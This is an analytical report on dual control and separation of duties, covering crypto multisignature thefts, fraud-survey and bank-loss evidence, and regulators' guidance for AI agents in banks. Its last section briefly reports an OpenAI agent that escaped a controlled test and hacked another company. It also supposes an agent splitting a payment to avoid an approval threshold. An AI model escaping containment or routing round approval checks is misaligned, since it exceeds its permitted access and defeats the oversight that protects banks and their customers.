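chance of theft = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen, a 2-of-3 wallet is about 34 times safer than a single key. If staff also have a 1% chance of losing each key, the exchange has a 0.03% chance of losing at least two and being locked out. In general, an m-of-n wallet becomes inaccessible once n − m + 1 keys are lost.

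| Wallet | Chance of theft | Chance of losing access |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 1% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Requiring every signature gives the best protection against thieves, but a 3-of-3 wallet is almost three times as likely as a single-key wallet to lock its owner out.

These figures are only right if the keys are independent of each other, and that independence is easy to lose. If two of the three keys are on one laptop, a thief who gets into it can empty the wallet. If the chance of that is 1%, the exchange is no safer from theft than with one key. It's also locked out if the laptop breaks. Keys on separate devices may still be in the same office. A 0.2% chance that a burglar takes all three would raise the risk of theft from 0.03% to about 0.23%.

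Devices in different cities can still share a defect. In August 2026, thieves used a software flaw in Coldcard, a popular offline bitcoin wallet, to take about $86 million, according to 24 Канал's *Новий злам поставив під сумнів готовність крипторинку до великих фінансів* (2026), a Ukrainian report. If all the signers read transactions in the same software, and there's a 0.5% chance that a thief has altered it, the risk is about 0.5% however many signatures the wallet requires. In the earlier formula for a second person, a signer who carefully reads a false screen counts towards r just as much as one who doesn't look.

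### Mt. Gox and Bitfinex

Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that once handled 80% of the world's bitcoin trade, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance hack 2026* (2026), went bankrupt in early 2014. Nilsson (2015), in *The missing MtGox bitcoins*, matched the exchange's leaked records against the blockchain and concluded that about 650,000 bitcoins were missing. Thieves had taken most or all of them from its "hot" wallet, the one connected to the internet, starting in late 2011. According to CyberScoop's *DOJ charges two Russian nationals with historic Mt. Gox hack*, American prosecutors later charged two Russians, who had allegedly got into a server that held the exchange's wallets. The article valued the theft at about $450 million.

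Mt. Gox assumed that nobody else had its keys, and nobody there seems to have compared its coins with what it owed customers. It kept reserve keys on paper, and staff scanned another sheet whenever the hot wallet ran low. Nilsson suspects they kept refilling the wallet without noticing the theft. A 2-of-3 hot wallet with its keys on separate machines would have stopped a thief who had reached only one server. A second signature on the refills probably wouldn't have helped, because each refill looked routine.

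Bitfinex, a Hong Kong exchange, adopted multisignature wallets in August 2015 with an outside firm, BitGo. Each customer's wallet had three keys, and any two could move the coins. BitGo held one key and Bitfinex held two, one online and one offline, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Hong Kong Bitcoin Exchange BitFinex Loses Nearly 120,000 Bitcoins in Hack*. A year later, a thief took almost 120,000 bitcoins, worth about $72 million, in just over three hours.

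How the thief did it is disputed. OCCRP's *Confidential Report Flags Bitfinex Security Lapses in Huge 2016 Hack* (2023) describes a leaked investigation that one of Bitfinex's owners commissioned. The investigation found that Bitfinex kept two of the three security keys needed for major operations on one device. The thief obtained two security tokens and raised the daily transfer limit in less than a minute. OCCRP could not confirm the findings independently, and it's unclear whether the thief broke into that device. Bitfinex calls the article factually incorrect. But if IEEE Spectrum has the division of keys right, anyone with both of Bitfinex's keys, including a thief, could move coins without BitGo's signature.

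### QuadrigaCX

QuadrigaCX, a Canadian exchange, announced in January 2019 that its founder, Gerald Cotten, had died in India the month before. *QuadrigaCX* (2020), a review by Ontario Securities Commission staff, found that Cotten had been the only person in control of customers' coins since 2016 and had lost or spent most of the missing money before he died. Many people had assumed that the coins still existed but were locked behind keys that only he knew.

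Customers lost at least C$169 million. About C$115 million of that came from Cotten's trading on his own exchange. He opened accounts under false names, credited them with money that did not exist, and traded against his customers. He lost another C$28 million of their assets by trading on other exchanges.

A second key holder would have helped less than the case suggests, because trades between Quadriga's customers took place in its internal records and Cotten's false credits needed no signature from any wallet. Someone other than Cotten had to compare customers' balances with the coins Quadriga held to catch them, which is separation of duties. A second signature would have been more useful against transfers to other exchanges, but Cotten told a contractor that an address at one of them was Quadriga's own offline storage, and a trusting co-signer might have believed him.

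### Ronin and Bybit

Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its online game, Axie Infinity. Players moved money between Ronin and Ethereum over a "bridge", which held the coins on one side while players used matching ones on the other. Nine computers called validators each had a key, and a withdrawal needed five signatures. If each key had an independent 1% chance of being stolen, a thief's chance of getting at least five would be about 1 in 82 million.

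In March 2022 thieves obtained signatures from five of the Ronin network's nine validators and withdrew 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million digital dollars. *Back to Building*, Ronin's account of the theft, explains that one company, Sky Mavis, ran four of the validators. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a rush of users, the organisation that ran another validator allowed the company to sign for it. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The thieves tricked a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's network and from there obtained all five signatures.

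Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user tried to withdraw money and couldn't. Estimates of the loss range from about $540 million to $625 million, probably because the price of ether rose during those six days. Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis then said it would require eight of nine signatures. Eight signatures are harder to steal, but two failed validators would be enough to block every withdrawal. Sky Mavis also planned to add validators, eventually more than 100, but they would help only if other organisations ran most of them.

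In February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion from Bybit, a Dubai exchange. Bybit's staff used Safe{Wallet}, another company's software, to read and sign transactions. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, hackers tricked one of Safe's developers and then got into Safe's cloud account, which let them alter what Bybit's signers saw. Three of the six key holders, presumably all Bybit employees, signed a transaction that gave the hackers control of the wallet, as Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) explains. The hackers emptied it within 13 blocks, or less than three minutes. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

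All three signatures were genuine, like the "fully authenticated" orders from Bangladesh Bank, and the wallet's program on the blockchain worked as designed. Bybit's arrangement depended on the signers knowing what they were signing. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security* advises signers to check the raw transaction data instead of trusting the display, but raw data is a long string of characters that few managers can read. It would be more practical to have each signer check the transaction on a separate device with different software. The wallet could also delay any change in who controls it by a day, since such changes should be rare.

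### Thefts in 2026

The security firm Blockaid counted $1.1 billion stolen in 212 incidents in the first half of 2026, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026). Almost four in five attacks exploited flaws in code, but misused privileged keys accounted for about $790 million, or 72% of the money. Hackers approached multisignature key holders through LinkedIn and compromised them in two of the four largest thefts, according to Blockaid's findings in The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026).

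Two large thefts took place in April. In one, hackers stole $285 million in 12 minutes from Drift, a trading platform, after using false identities to build relationships, some of them in person. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns of this risk wherever a small group can approve large actions.

KelpDAO lost $292 million after hackers forged a message between two blockchains. LayerZero, whose bridge technology KelpDAO used, says KelpDAO relied on a single verifier to approve such messages despite repeated recommendations to use several (Rekt News, *Wrong Attack Surface*). LayerZero ran that verifier, so it has a reason to blame its customer. If the account is accurate, KelpDAO resembles Choice Escrow, which turned down dual control when its bank offered it.

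In September about 4,000 bitcoins, worth $320 million, left a wallet belonging to Liquid, a network that more than 80 firms manage together. The people who took the coins later returned 3,400 of them. Liquid said its key was not compromised. One security executive thought a bug had let someone create false claims on the coins, according to The Straits Times' *Bitcoin network says $405 million stolen in latest crypto hack* (2026), whose headline gives the loss in Singapore dollars. If so, sharing the key among any number of honest firms would not have protected the coins.

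A breach in October at Binance, the world's largest exchange, had an estimated impact of $6.3 billion, more than four times Bybit's loss. Binance said about $3 billion had been located and frozen, and a co-founder promised to cover all losses. Khaleej Times does not report the cause, so the breach is not yet evidence for or against shared keys.

### Who asked for shared keys

Some of the pressure on Bitfinex to adopt multisignature wallets came from a regulator, but the dates make it hard to say how much. IEEE Spectrum reported that the CFTC's investigation had compelled the exchange to adopt them. According to the CFTC, however, Bitfinex first adopted them in August 2015, and contacted the regulator on 17 September after learning that it might be under investigation. In January 2016, while the investigation was under way, Bitfinex extended the wallets to customers who traded with borrowed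 money. The investigation may well explain that extension, but it explains the original decision only if Bitfinex had heard about the investigation by August.

The CFTC objected that customers who bought bitcoins with borrowed money never took possession of them. It wasn't trying to stop thieves, either. The new wallets didn't satisfy the agency, because Bitfinex still controlled the keys. The CFTC fined the exchange $75,000 in June 2016, two months before the theft.

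Customers' fears probably influenced the industry more. In a 2018 email, Cotten claimed that Quadriga kept customers' coins in "secure and offline multi-signature wallets". This was untrue, but he would have had little reason to say it unless customers found it reassuring. By then the industry also had its own security standard, which Bitfinex had broken in 2016, according to the leaked report.

Some firms protected their coins poorly despite the fear of losing them. In January 2018, four years after Mt. Gox failed, thieves took $530 million from the online wallet of Coincheck, another Tokyo exchange.

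Insurers, auditors and most regulators seem to have followed the move to shared keys rather than prompted it. After Quadriga collapsed, BitGo offered insurance against a similar lockout, according to a headline listed with *Cryptocurrency Firm Quadriga Collapsed Due to Late Founder's Ponzi Scheme* (Saminather, 2020). That shows a custody firm using insurance to attract customers, not an insurer forcing an exchange to share its keys. Rekt News complains that in one of the recent cases, two auditing firms approved the code without asking who was allowed to sign.

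Mike Belshe, BitGo's chief executive, says in Traders Union's *Mike Belshe* that Canada has since introduced rules requiring exchanges to keep customers' assets separate and have outside audits. He says BitGo had similar procedures a decade ago, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because BitGo sells custody services. New York, Japan, Hong Kong and the European Union now license or register firms that hold customers' coins, which lets their regulators make safe custody a condition of doing business.

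Few figures exist on how many firms divide control of their keys. At the time of the Bybit theft, Safe's software protected more than $100 billion in over seven million accounts, according to Blockworks. The average was about $14,000 per account, so many of them must be small. Not every account has several signers, either. PaySpace Magazine's *Криптокит втратив $38 млн через експлойт із мультипідписом* (2025) reported that in December 2025 a wealthy investor lost up to $38 million from a "1-of-1" multisignature wallet, which needed only one signature.

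### Whether the signers were independent

Crypto firms come closer than banks or listed companies to adopting dual control solely to prevent losses. An exchange that loses its coins can fail within days, and key-sharing software is cheap. But many firms required several keys or signatures without making the signers independent. Bitfinex apparently held two of three keys, Sky Mavis could produce five of nine signatures, and Bybit's signers relied on the same display. These cases are all thefts, so they can't show how common the problem is.

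Making signers independent takes more than issuing a second key. An outside signer needs to be available at weekends, have their own way of checking each transfer, and be free to refuse the chief executive. Employees who hold the keys can stop a dishonest colleague, but may well sign if their boss tells them to. Sky Mavis gave up some of its signers' independence to cope with a busy month.

Customers can't easily reward a firm that pays for independent signers, because the blockchain shows that three keys were used to sign a transfer but not whether the keys belong to three organisations or are all stored on one laptop.

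## Evidence on whether the controls reduce fraud and loss

Most of the cases so far, from Barings to Bybit, are failures. Studies of many companies are a better guide to how well the controls work, but most of the available ones measure internal controls in general, so their evidence on dual control and separation of duties is mostly indirect.

### The fraud examiners' survey

Some widely quoted figures come from *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE asked members to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 in which staff or owners defrauded their own organization. The investigation had to be complete, and the member had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. The median loss was $104,000,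 and the median fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it.

Members also reported which of 18 controls the victim had at the time. ACFE compared the median loss at organisations that had each control with the median at those that didn't:

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% |
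| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% |
| Job rotation or mandatory leave | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% |
| Formal fraud risk assessments | $80,000 | $150,000 | 47% |
| Fraud training for managers | $84,000 | $150,000 | 44% |
| Fraud training for employees | $85,000 | $141,000 | 40% |
| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 | 36% |
| External audit of the accounts | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
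| Internal audit department | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
| Hotline | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
| External audit of controls over financial reporting | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
| Management certification of the accounts | $100,000 | $148,000 | 32% |
| Anti-fraud policy | $90,000 | $126,000 | 29% |
| Independent audit committee | $100,000 | $125,000 | 20% |
| Dedicated fraud team | $100,000 | $125,000 | 20% |
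| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 7% |

The list includes neither separation of duties nor dual control. The closest control on it is probably job rotation or mandatory leave, which has someone else temporarily do the embezzler's job. Only 27% of the victim organisations had this control. They found the fraud after a median of 8 months, compared with 12 months for the others.

### Why the comparison doesn't show cause

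Organisations with a code of conduct lost half as much as those without one, the same difference as for surprise audits. A surprise audit can catch a thief, but a document most employees read once is unlikely to reduce losses as much. The more likely explanation is that organisations with a code are better run in other ways.

Suppose a code has no effect on losses, and well-run companies catch a thief after he has taken $60,000 while badly run ones catch him after $160,000. If 80% of companies with a code are well run, but only 20% of companies without one are, the average loss is $80,000 with a code and $140,000 without. The code would appear to cut losses by 43%.

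Companies that have one of the 18 controls also tend to have others, so the difference measured for each control includes the effects of the others. Multiplying the differences for the top five would imply that together they cut losses by 97%, which is not believable.

Large organisations are more likely to have these controls, but their median loss is similar to that of small ones, which is hard to explain if the table is taken at face value. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 79% had management review and 92% had an internal audit department, compared with 41% and 38% of smaller ones. The median loss was $123,000 at organisations with 10,000 or more employees and $126,000 at those with fewer than 100. The controls may have little effect, or they may be holding down losses that would otherwise be far bigger, since large organisations have more to steal.

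ACFE carefully describes controls as "associated with" lower losses, but it is less careful about fraud training. It reports that employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud if their employer gave fraud training, because 71% of the employees who submitted such tips had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the victim organizations trained their employees, so trained employees would supply about 67% of the tips even if training had no effect. On these figures, trained employees were about a fifth more likely to submit such a tip.

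The survey is also limited because it includes only frauds that somebody detected and solved. There is no case to report when a control stops a theft completely, and a control that uncovers a huge fraud that would otherwise have stayed hidden makes the organisations that use it look worse.

The survey is better evidence about why organisations adopt controls than about whether controls reduce losses. After the fraud, 80% of the victims changed their controls. Of those, 37% introduced new management reviews. The victims that made changes had lost a median of $120,000, compared with $50,000 for those that didn't. This fits the banks and exchanges that tightened their controls only after a large loss.

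### Theft by one person and theft by several

A second person should be most useful against someone stealing alone. In ACFE's survey, about half the frauds were of this kind:

| Number of offenders | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

A control that works against lone thieves raises the share of collusion among the thefts that remain, so the 49% rate of collusion in the frauds does not show that thieves easily find accomplices. Suppose a company suffers ten thefts, six by lone clerks who take $20,000 each and four by groups that take $300,000 each. If separating duties stops all six lone thefts, collusion rises from 40% of thefts to 100% and the median loss rises from $20,000 to $300,000, even though the company loses $120,000 less in total.

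The higher losses in group frauds don't show how much an accomplice adds to the loss. ACFE suggests that several people can get around controls more easily, which is plausible. But thieves may also be more likely to recruit accomplices when they are already planning a large theft, since a small one leaves little to share.

Many accomplices don't work for the victim. Other employees made up 48% of accomplices, vendors 29% and customers 11%. Suppose a purchasing manager takes a bribe to buy paper at twice the market price. The clerk enters a genuine invoice, the officer finds that it matches the order, and the bookkeeper records it correctly. Even though their duties are fully separated, the company pays double unless someone compares the price with what other suppliers charge. This gap is serious because 45% of all the cases involved corruption, which includes bribery and conflicts of interest.

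The survey offers some support for the idea that people who steal like to work alone. Investigators recalled that 12% of offenders had been controlling or unwilling to share duties. The median fraud lasted at least 18 months in cases where they recalled this or a refusal to take holidays. Similarly, Toshihide Iguchi kept his custody job at Daiwa for years after he became a trader. But investigators knew who was guilty when they described these traits, and the survey doesn't cover the many honest employees who dislike sharing their work.

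Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. In the United States and Canada, where ACFE had the most cases, account reconciliation exposed only 5%. That figure could understate the value of reconciliation. A clerk who matches the bank statement every morning may catch a theft while it is small, and a small theft is unlikely to be an investigator's largest case in almost two years. The figures also suggest that splitting up a task helps because more people see the payment and can report it.

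### Losses at American banks

Researchers can compare banks that suffered losses, from fraud or other causes, with banks that didn't. In *The Determinants of Operational Risk in U.S. Financial Institutions*, Chernobai, Jorion and Yu (2011) examined publicly reported losses from 1980 to 2005 and traced most of them to a breakdown of internal control.

That finding is weaker evidence than it seems. Operational risk is defined to include failed processes and people, so most operational losses will look like control failures to someone who studies them afterwards. Newspapers and other public sources also miss many losses, including some large ones.

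The firms that had losses tended to be younger, more complex and more likely to default on their debts. Their chief executives held more stock options and received larger bonuses relative to their salaries. The firms also had more antitakeover provisions, which make it harder for an outsider to buy a company and replace its managers. Their chief executives therefore gained more from a rising share price and had less to fear from a takeover, and may have had little interest in paying for people whose checks slow the business down. But young, complex firms may have had weak controls regardless of who ran them.

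Regulators' judgements of banks support the same conclusion. *Operational Risk and Risk Management Quality* (Abdymomunov and Mihov, 2017) linked operational risk at American companies that own banks to regulators' assessments of how well those companies managed risk. Examiners see far more of a bank than newspaper reporters do. But an examiner who has just learned of a large loss may mark the bank down because of it, so a poor rating is good evidence only if it came before the loss.

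Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at the 74 largest listed American bank companies. Companies that scored high in 2006 had less exposure to the private mortgage securities that did so much damage in the financial crisis. Although these were authorised investments rather than thefts, the result suggests that staff who are independent of the traders can restrain them. That is relevant to what went wrong at UBS, where the operations staff thought their main job was to help the traders.

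Daily checks seem to miss the frauds that end up as recorded losses. According to *Operational and Cyber Risks in the Financial Sector*, operational losses take more than a year on average to discover and record, and internal fraud takes longer. Losses were lower where supervision was better. But loss data can't show how often a back office stops fraud, because a false trade that it cancels early usually causes no loss. To measure that, a bank would have to count the cancelled trades itself.

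### Fraud by those at the top

In ACFE's survey, the losses rose steeply with the offender's rank:

| Offender | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

Executives' frauds lasted almost three times as long as employees' frauds, but the median loss was more than nine times as large, so time explains only part of the gap. Another part arises because executives commit a lot of financial statement fraud, and ACFE counts the whole misstatement as the loss in those cases. Executives also have access to more money. In banking, the median loss was $64,000 for employees and $1.4 million for executives.

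Executives got off more lightly too. Their organisations gave no internal punishment to 12% of them, compared with 2% of employees.

In the first edition (1996), employees committed 58% of the frauds, and owners and executives committed 12%. We would expect the shift towards senior offenders if controls had mostly stopped clerks. But the comparison is weak because the first survey covered only American cases and collected them differently.

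Accountants have long disagreed about whether controls can restrain the people who run a company. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, wrote in 2005 that otherwise effective controls can't be relied on to stop senior managers from falsifying the accounts, because managers can override them. According to the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017), some sceptics went further and argued that a crooked chief executive would welcome strong controls, because they would keep his subordinates from stealing and leave more for him. SEC commissioner Goldschmid, however, claimed that strong controls significantly deter managers from fraud.

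*Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) is the best test of this. It covers 14,093 annual auditors' opinions on companies' controls under Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for financial years ending between late 2004 and 2007. The auditors found at least one material weakness in 1,488 of them. The paper uses settled shareholder lawsuits and federal enforcement actions to identify accounting frauds that came to light at these companies within the next three years. There were 127 frauds, and the chief executive or the finance chief was named in 115 of the cases.

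Companies with a material weakness in their internal controls were 1.24 percentage points more likely to have a fraud revealed, after adjustment for differences such as size, sales growth and mergers. The average rate was 1.6%. A second comparison paired each of these companies with a similar one whose auditor had never reported a weakness. Frauds came to light after 2.49% of the audit opinions that reported a weakness and 0.92% of the others. The first rate is 2.7 times the second, but the comparison rests on 35 cases in the first group and 13 in the second.

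A material weakness is a useful but far from reliable warning of fraud. Fewer than 3% of the opinions that reported one were followed by a revealed fraud within three years. According to the American Accounting Association, auditors had reported a material weakness before only 36 of the 127 frauds and had found none before the other 91.

The report of a weakness might also have prompted lawyers or regulators to investigate, so that companies reporting one were caught more often without committing more fraud. But the result held when Donelson and colleagues dropped the three cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the weakness, and when they allowed for extra work by auditors the following year. Companies with a reported weakness also scored more than twice as high on a measure based on signs of manipulation in the accounts themselves, such as unusual sales growth. This measure doesn't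 depend on anyone having discovered a fraud, though a high score doesn't prove there was one.

Weak controls predicted only frauds that were already under way while the controls were weak, not frauds that began later or misleading statements outside the accounts. If careless or dishonest managers caused both the weak controls and the fraud, weak controls should have predicted those too. The pattern suggests that weak controls gave managers an opportunity to commit fraud.

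Weaknesses that affect the whole company, such as poorly trained accounting staff or a feeble internal audit department, predicted fraud, but those confined to one account or process did not. Of the 27 frauds that were under way when the auditor reported a weakness, only five were in an area the auditor had criticised.

This is discouraging for separation of duties as a restraint on executives. Letting a clerk both create suppliers and approve invoices would normally count as a weakness in one process, and weaknesses of that kind didn't predict fraud by executives. A likely reason is that a finance chief who wants to inflate profits doesn't need the clerk's permissions, because he can order someone to make an entry. An accountant who understands the entry, or an internal auditor who can take it to the board, may stop him.

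The evidence isn't strong enough to dismiss the smaller weaknesses, though. Only 571 opinions reported process weaknesses alone. At the average rate of 1.6%, we would expect about nine frauds among them, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect. Companies also fail to report many weaknesses until after they have corrected their accounts, so some of the companies counted as sound had weak controls.

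In the paired sample, frauds took longer to come to light at companies that later received a clean opinion on their controls than at companies that did not. Donelson and colleagues found this hard to interpret, and suggested that some companies did enough to satisfy the auditor without fixing the problem. Another, simpler explanation is that a company receives its next opinion about a year later, so a fraud that comes to light within a few months cannot be counted in the clean-opinion group.

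### Errors

The evidence that controls matter for honest mistakes is older and less disputed. Donelson and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which Ashbaugh-Skaife and others found that companies with weak controls had less reliable accruals (entries for money earned or owed but not yet paid), and attributed most of the link to errors rather than deliberate manipulation. Donelson and colleagues also cite a working paper by Feng and Li (2010), in which companies with material weaknesses had to correct their published accounts more than twice as often as others. Feng and Li left out cases where the correction might have led the auditor to report the weakness.

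These studies cover every kind of control over the accounts, from staff training to software, so they can't show how many mistakes a second approver catches. A checker should catch a misplaced decimal point by comparing the invoice with the order, but won't catch a mistake if he and the maker misunderstand the software in the same way, as happened at Citibank with the Revlon loan. A company would need to know which sort of mistake its staff make more often to predict the benefit of a second approver.

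### What a direct test would take

None of these studies compares similar staff doing the same work with and without a second person. That comparison would isolate the value of dual control or separation of duties, but it is hard to make because theft is rare. Suppose 1% of employees steal in a year and a second approver halves that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a bank would need about 4,700 employees with a second approver and 4,700 without one for a year. It would also have to find the thefts in both groups. If the approvers mainly helped the bank discover thefts, the group with approvers could appear to steal more.

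A bank could measure its checkers' attention much more cheaply. It could add 200 false payments to the ordinary queue, then count and stop any that the checkers approved. If they approved 80, then r, the chance that an honest second person doesn't look, would be about 40%, give or take 7 percentage points. The bank could repeat the test after halving each checker's workload, or after making checkers phone the customer about unusual payments. Staff who knew about the tests might read more carefully, which the bank would presumably welcome.

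Testing checkers with false payments wouldn't show how readily staff collude, because nobody offers the checker a share of the money. Nor would it show what a checker does when the chief executive rings to ask for a payment. A board could test that by having the chief executive ask for payments that break the rules and counting how many staff refuse. The result would be too optimistic if staff guessed it was a test, and a chief executive who meant to steal would have good reason not to take part.

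## AI agents in banks and staff at AI companies under the same controls

Banks are starting to give some of their clerks' work to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks such as payments with little human help. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial-sector respondents said they used agents, but more than half of those were only running pilots, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could work alone for hours, but its chief analytics officer said longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human oversight reaches its limits*.

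Supervisors have mostly responded by adapting controls that banks already use on staff.

### Approval of an agent's payments

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its decisions are not binding. In June 2026 it published draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. For agents that handle money, the draft suggests requiring human approval or dual authorisation for payments above a certain value. A bank could also keep its agents out of the payment system, so that a person has to execute any payment an agent prepares.

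Several other suggestions would be familiar to a bank auditor. Each agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and its own identifier so that the log shows which agent did what. To separate duties among the staff, the employees who monitor an agent after its launch should not be the ones who designed it. A developer may be too ready to explain away faults in her own work.

Suppose a bank's agent reads suppliers' invoices and enters 2,000 payments a day, of which 100 are large enough to need approval. An officer who spends three minutes on each needs five hours to check them. If the bank lowers the threshold so that 600 payments need approval, the checking takes 30 hours, which is a day's work for about four people.

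The smaller payments can still add up to a large loss. If the agent misreads a new invoice layout and overpays each of the other 1,900 suppliers by £200, the bank loses £380,000 in a day and no approver sees any of the payments. A clerk could make the same mistake but would need weeks to enter that many payments. A limit on the daily total therefore matters more for an agent than for a clerk.

The FSB also wants banks to investigate "rubber-stamping", where staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. This is sensible, but an approval rate is hard to interpret. If the agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, there is a 61% chance that a batch of 500 contains no mistakes, and a careful officer would then approve them all, as would an officer who read nothing. Planting false payments in the queue would help show which officers check what they approve.

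### Why the FSB dropped "synthetic employees"

In its June draft, the FSB suggested that banks adapt their human resources controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". It removed this comparison from its final report on 15 October, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB now asks firms to recognise that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

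An employee who has to clear every invoice by Friday knows not to split a large payment to avoid needing a manager's approval. An agent with the same instruction might split it because that is the quickest way to finish and no rule forbids it. A bank that screens job applicants for honesty has no equivalent test for whether an agent would do this.

Deterrence works less well on AI agents than on bank staff. The risk of losing their jobs or going to prison keeps some clerks from stealing, but an agent can't be fired or jailed. Mandatory leave might still help. A bank could switch an agent off for two weeks and have staff do its work, and the staff might find errors that the agent had been repeating for months.

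An agent can also change faster than an employee. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the final report warns that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they get new tools or prompts. If a bank tests an agent in March and connects it to the payment system in June, the March tests may reveal little about what it will do with that access.

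Controls can remain just as strong without the comparison. A payment cap, for example, limits what an agent can do however it reasons. CNA reports that the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents, calling more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asking firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos a que un humano supervise la IA* (2026) adds that banks will sometimes have to prohibit certain actions. Where a bank can't isolate an agent from its network, the FSB recommends limiting the agent's contact with other systems and agents.

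Banks' reasons for adopting these measures differ from those after the collapse of Barings. The incident that CNA mentions as a cause of policymakers' concern happened outside banking. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Supervisors may therefore be acting before a bank suffers a comparable loss, but so far they are mostly giving advice. The FSB calls its 12 practices a menu, not an international standard. In its response to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, asked that the final report stay based on principles and that nobody turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements (GFMA, 2026).

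### The Comptroller's four tiers

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, went into more detail on 4 November. Its Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), announced a framework that helps examiners evaluate how banks use AI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the framework also covers ordinary tools such as customer-service chatbots.

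The OCC sorts uses of AI into four tiers, mainly by how much harm a mistake could do and how independently the system acts. Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or money, and Tier 4 covers tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Autonomous payment agents are in Tier 1, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). AI that helps staff decide whether to grant a loan is in Tier 2, according to examples quoted in Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

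The technology's sophistication matters less. The OCC points out that a simple program with permission to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The tiers don't come with fixed controls, so the bank has to choose them. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that higher-risk uses may call for tighter limits on autonomy, more substantive human oversight and more rigorous testing.

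Because autonomy affects the tier, a bank could make a payment agent look safer by adding a human approver. But if the approver accepts everything, the agent is in practice as autonomous as before. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the OCC cautions that approval may not provide meaningful oversight if it amounts to little more than clicking a button. A reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject what the system proposes. An officer who has to check 600 payments in one day may have the first three but lacks the capacity.

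The OCC distinguishes this kind of approval, known as human-in-the-loop control, from human-on-the-loop control, in which a person watches the system work and can step in. Stepping in after a payment has been made is of little use if the bank can't recall it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility among the factors that may determine how closely people should be involved.

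The OCC's framework creates no new duty for banks. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes the language as largely permissive, since it covers what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. A departure from the framework is not enough for an examiner to issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank fix something. The examiner must still meet the agency's usual standards for legal violations or unsafe practices.

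Banks still have reasons to take the framework seriously. It gives examiners questions to ask about generative AI and agents, which the OCC and other agencies left out of their April 2026 guidance on models, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) points out. A bank also remains liable under existing law when its AI makes a mistake. Crowell & Moring expects that banks may have to prove that their human oversight is real, for example with records of approvals and interventions. A log that shows an officer approving 600 payments in 20 minutes would be weak evidence of real oversight.

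### When maker and checker are both AI

Paying four people to check one agent's work removes much of the saving, so a bank will be tempted to have a second agent do the checking. The FSB's draft allows for machines doing most of the active monitoring in some cases, as long as institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability.

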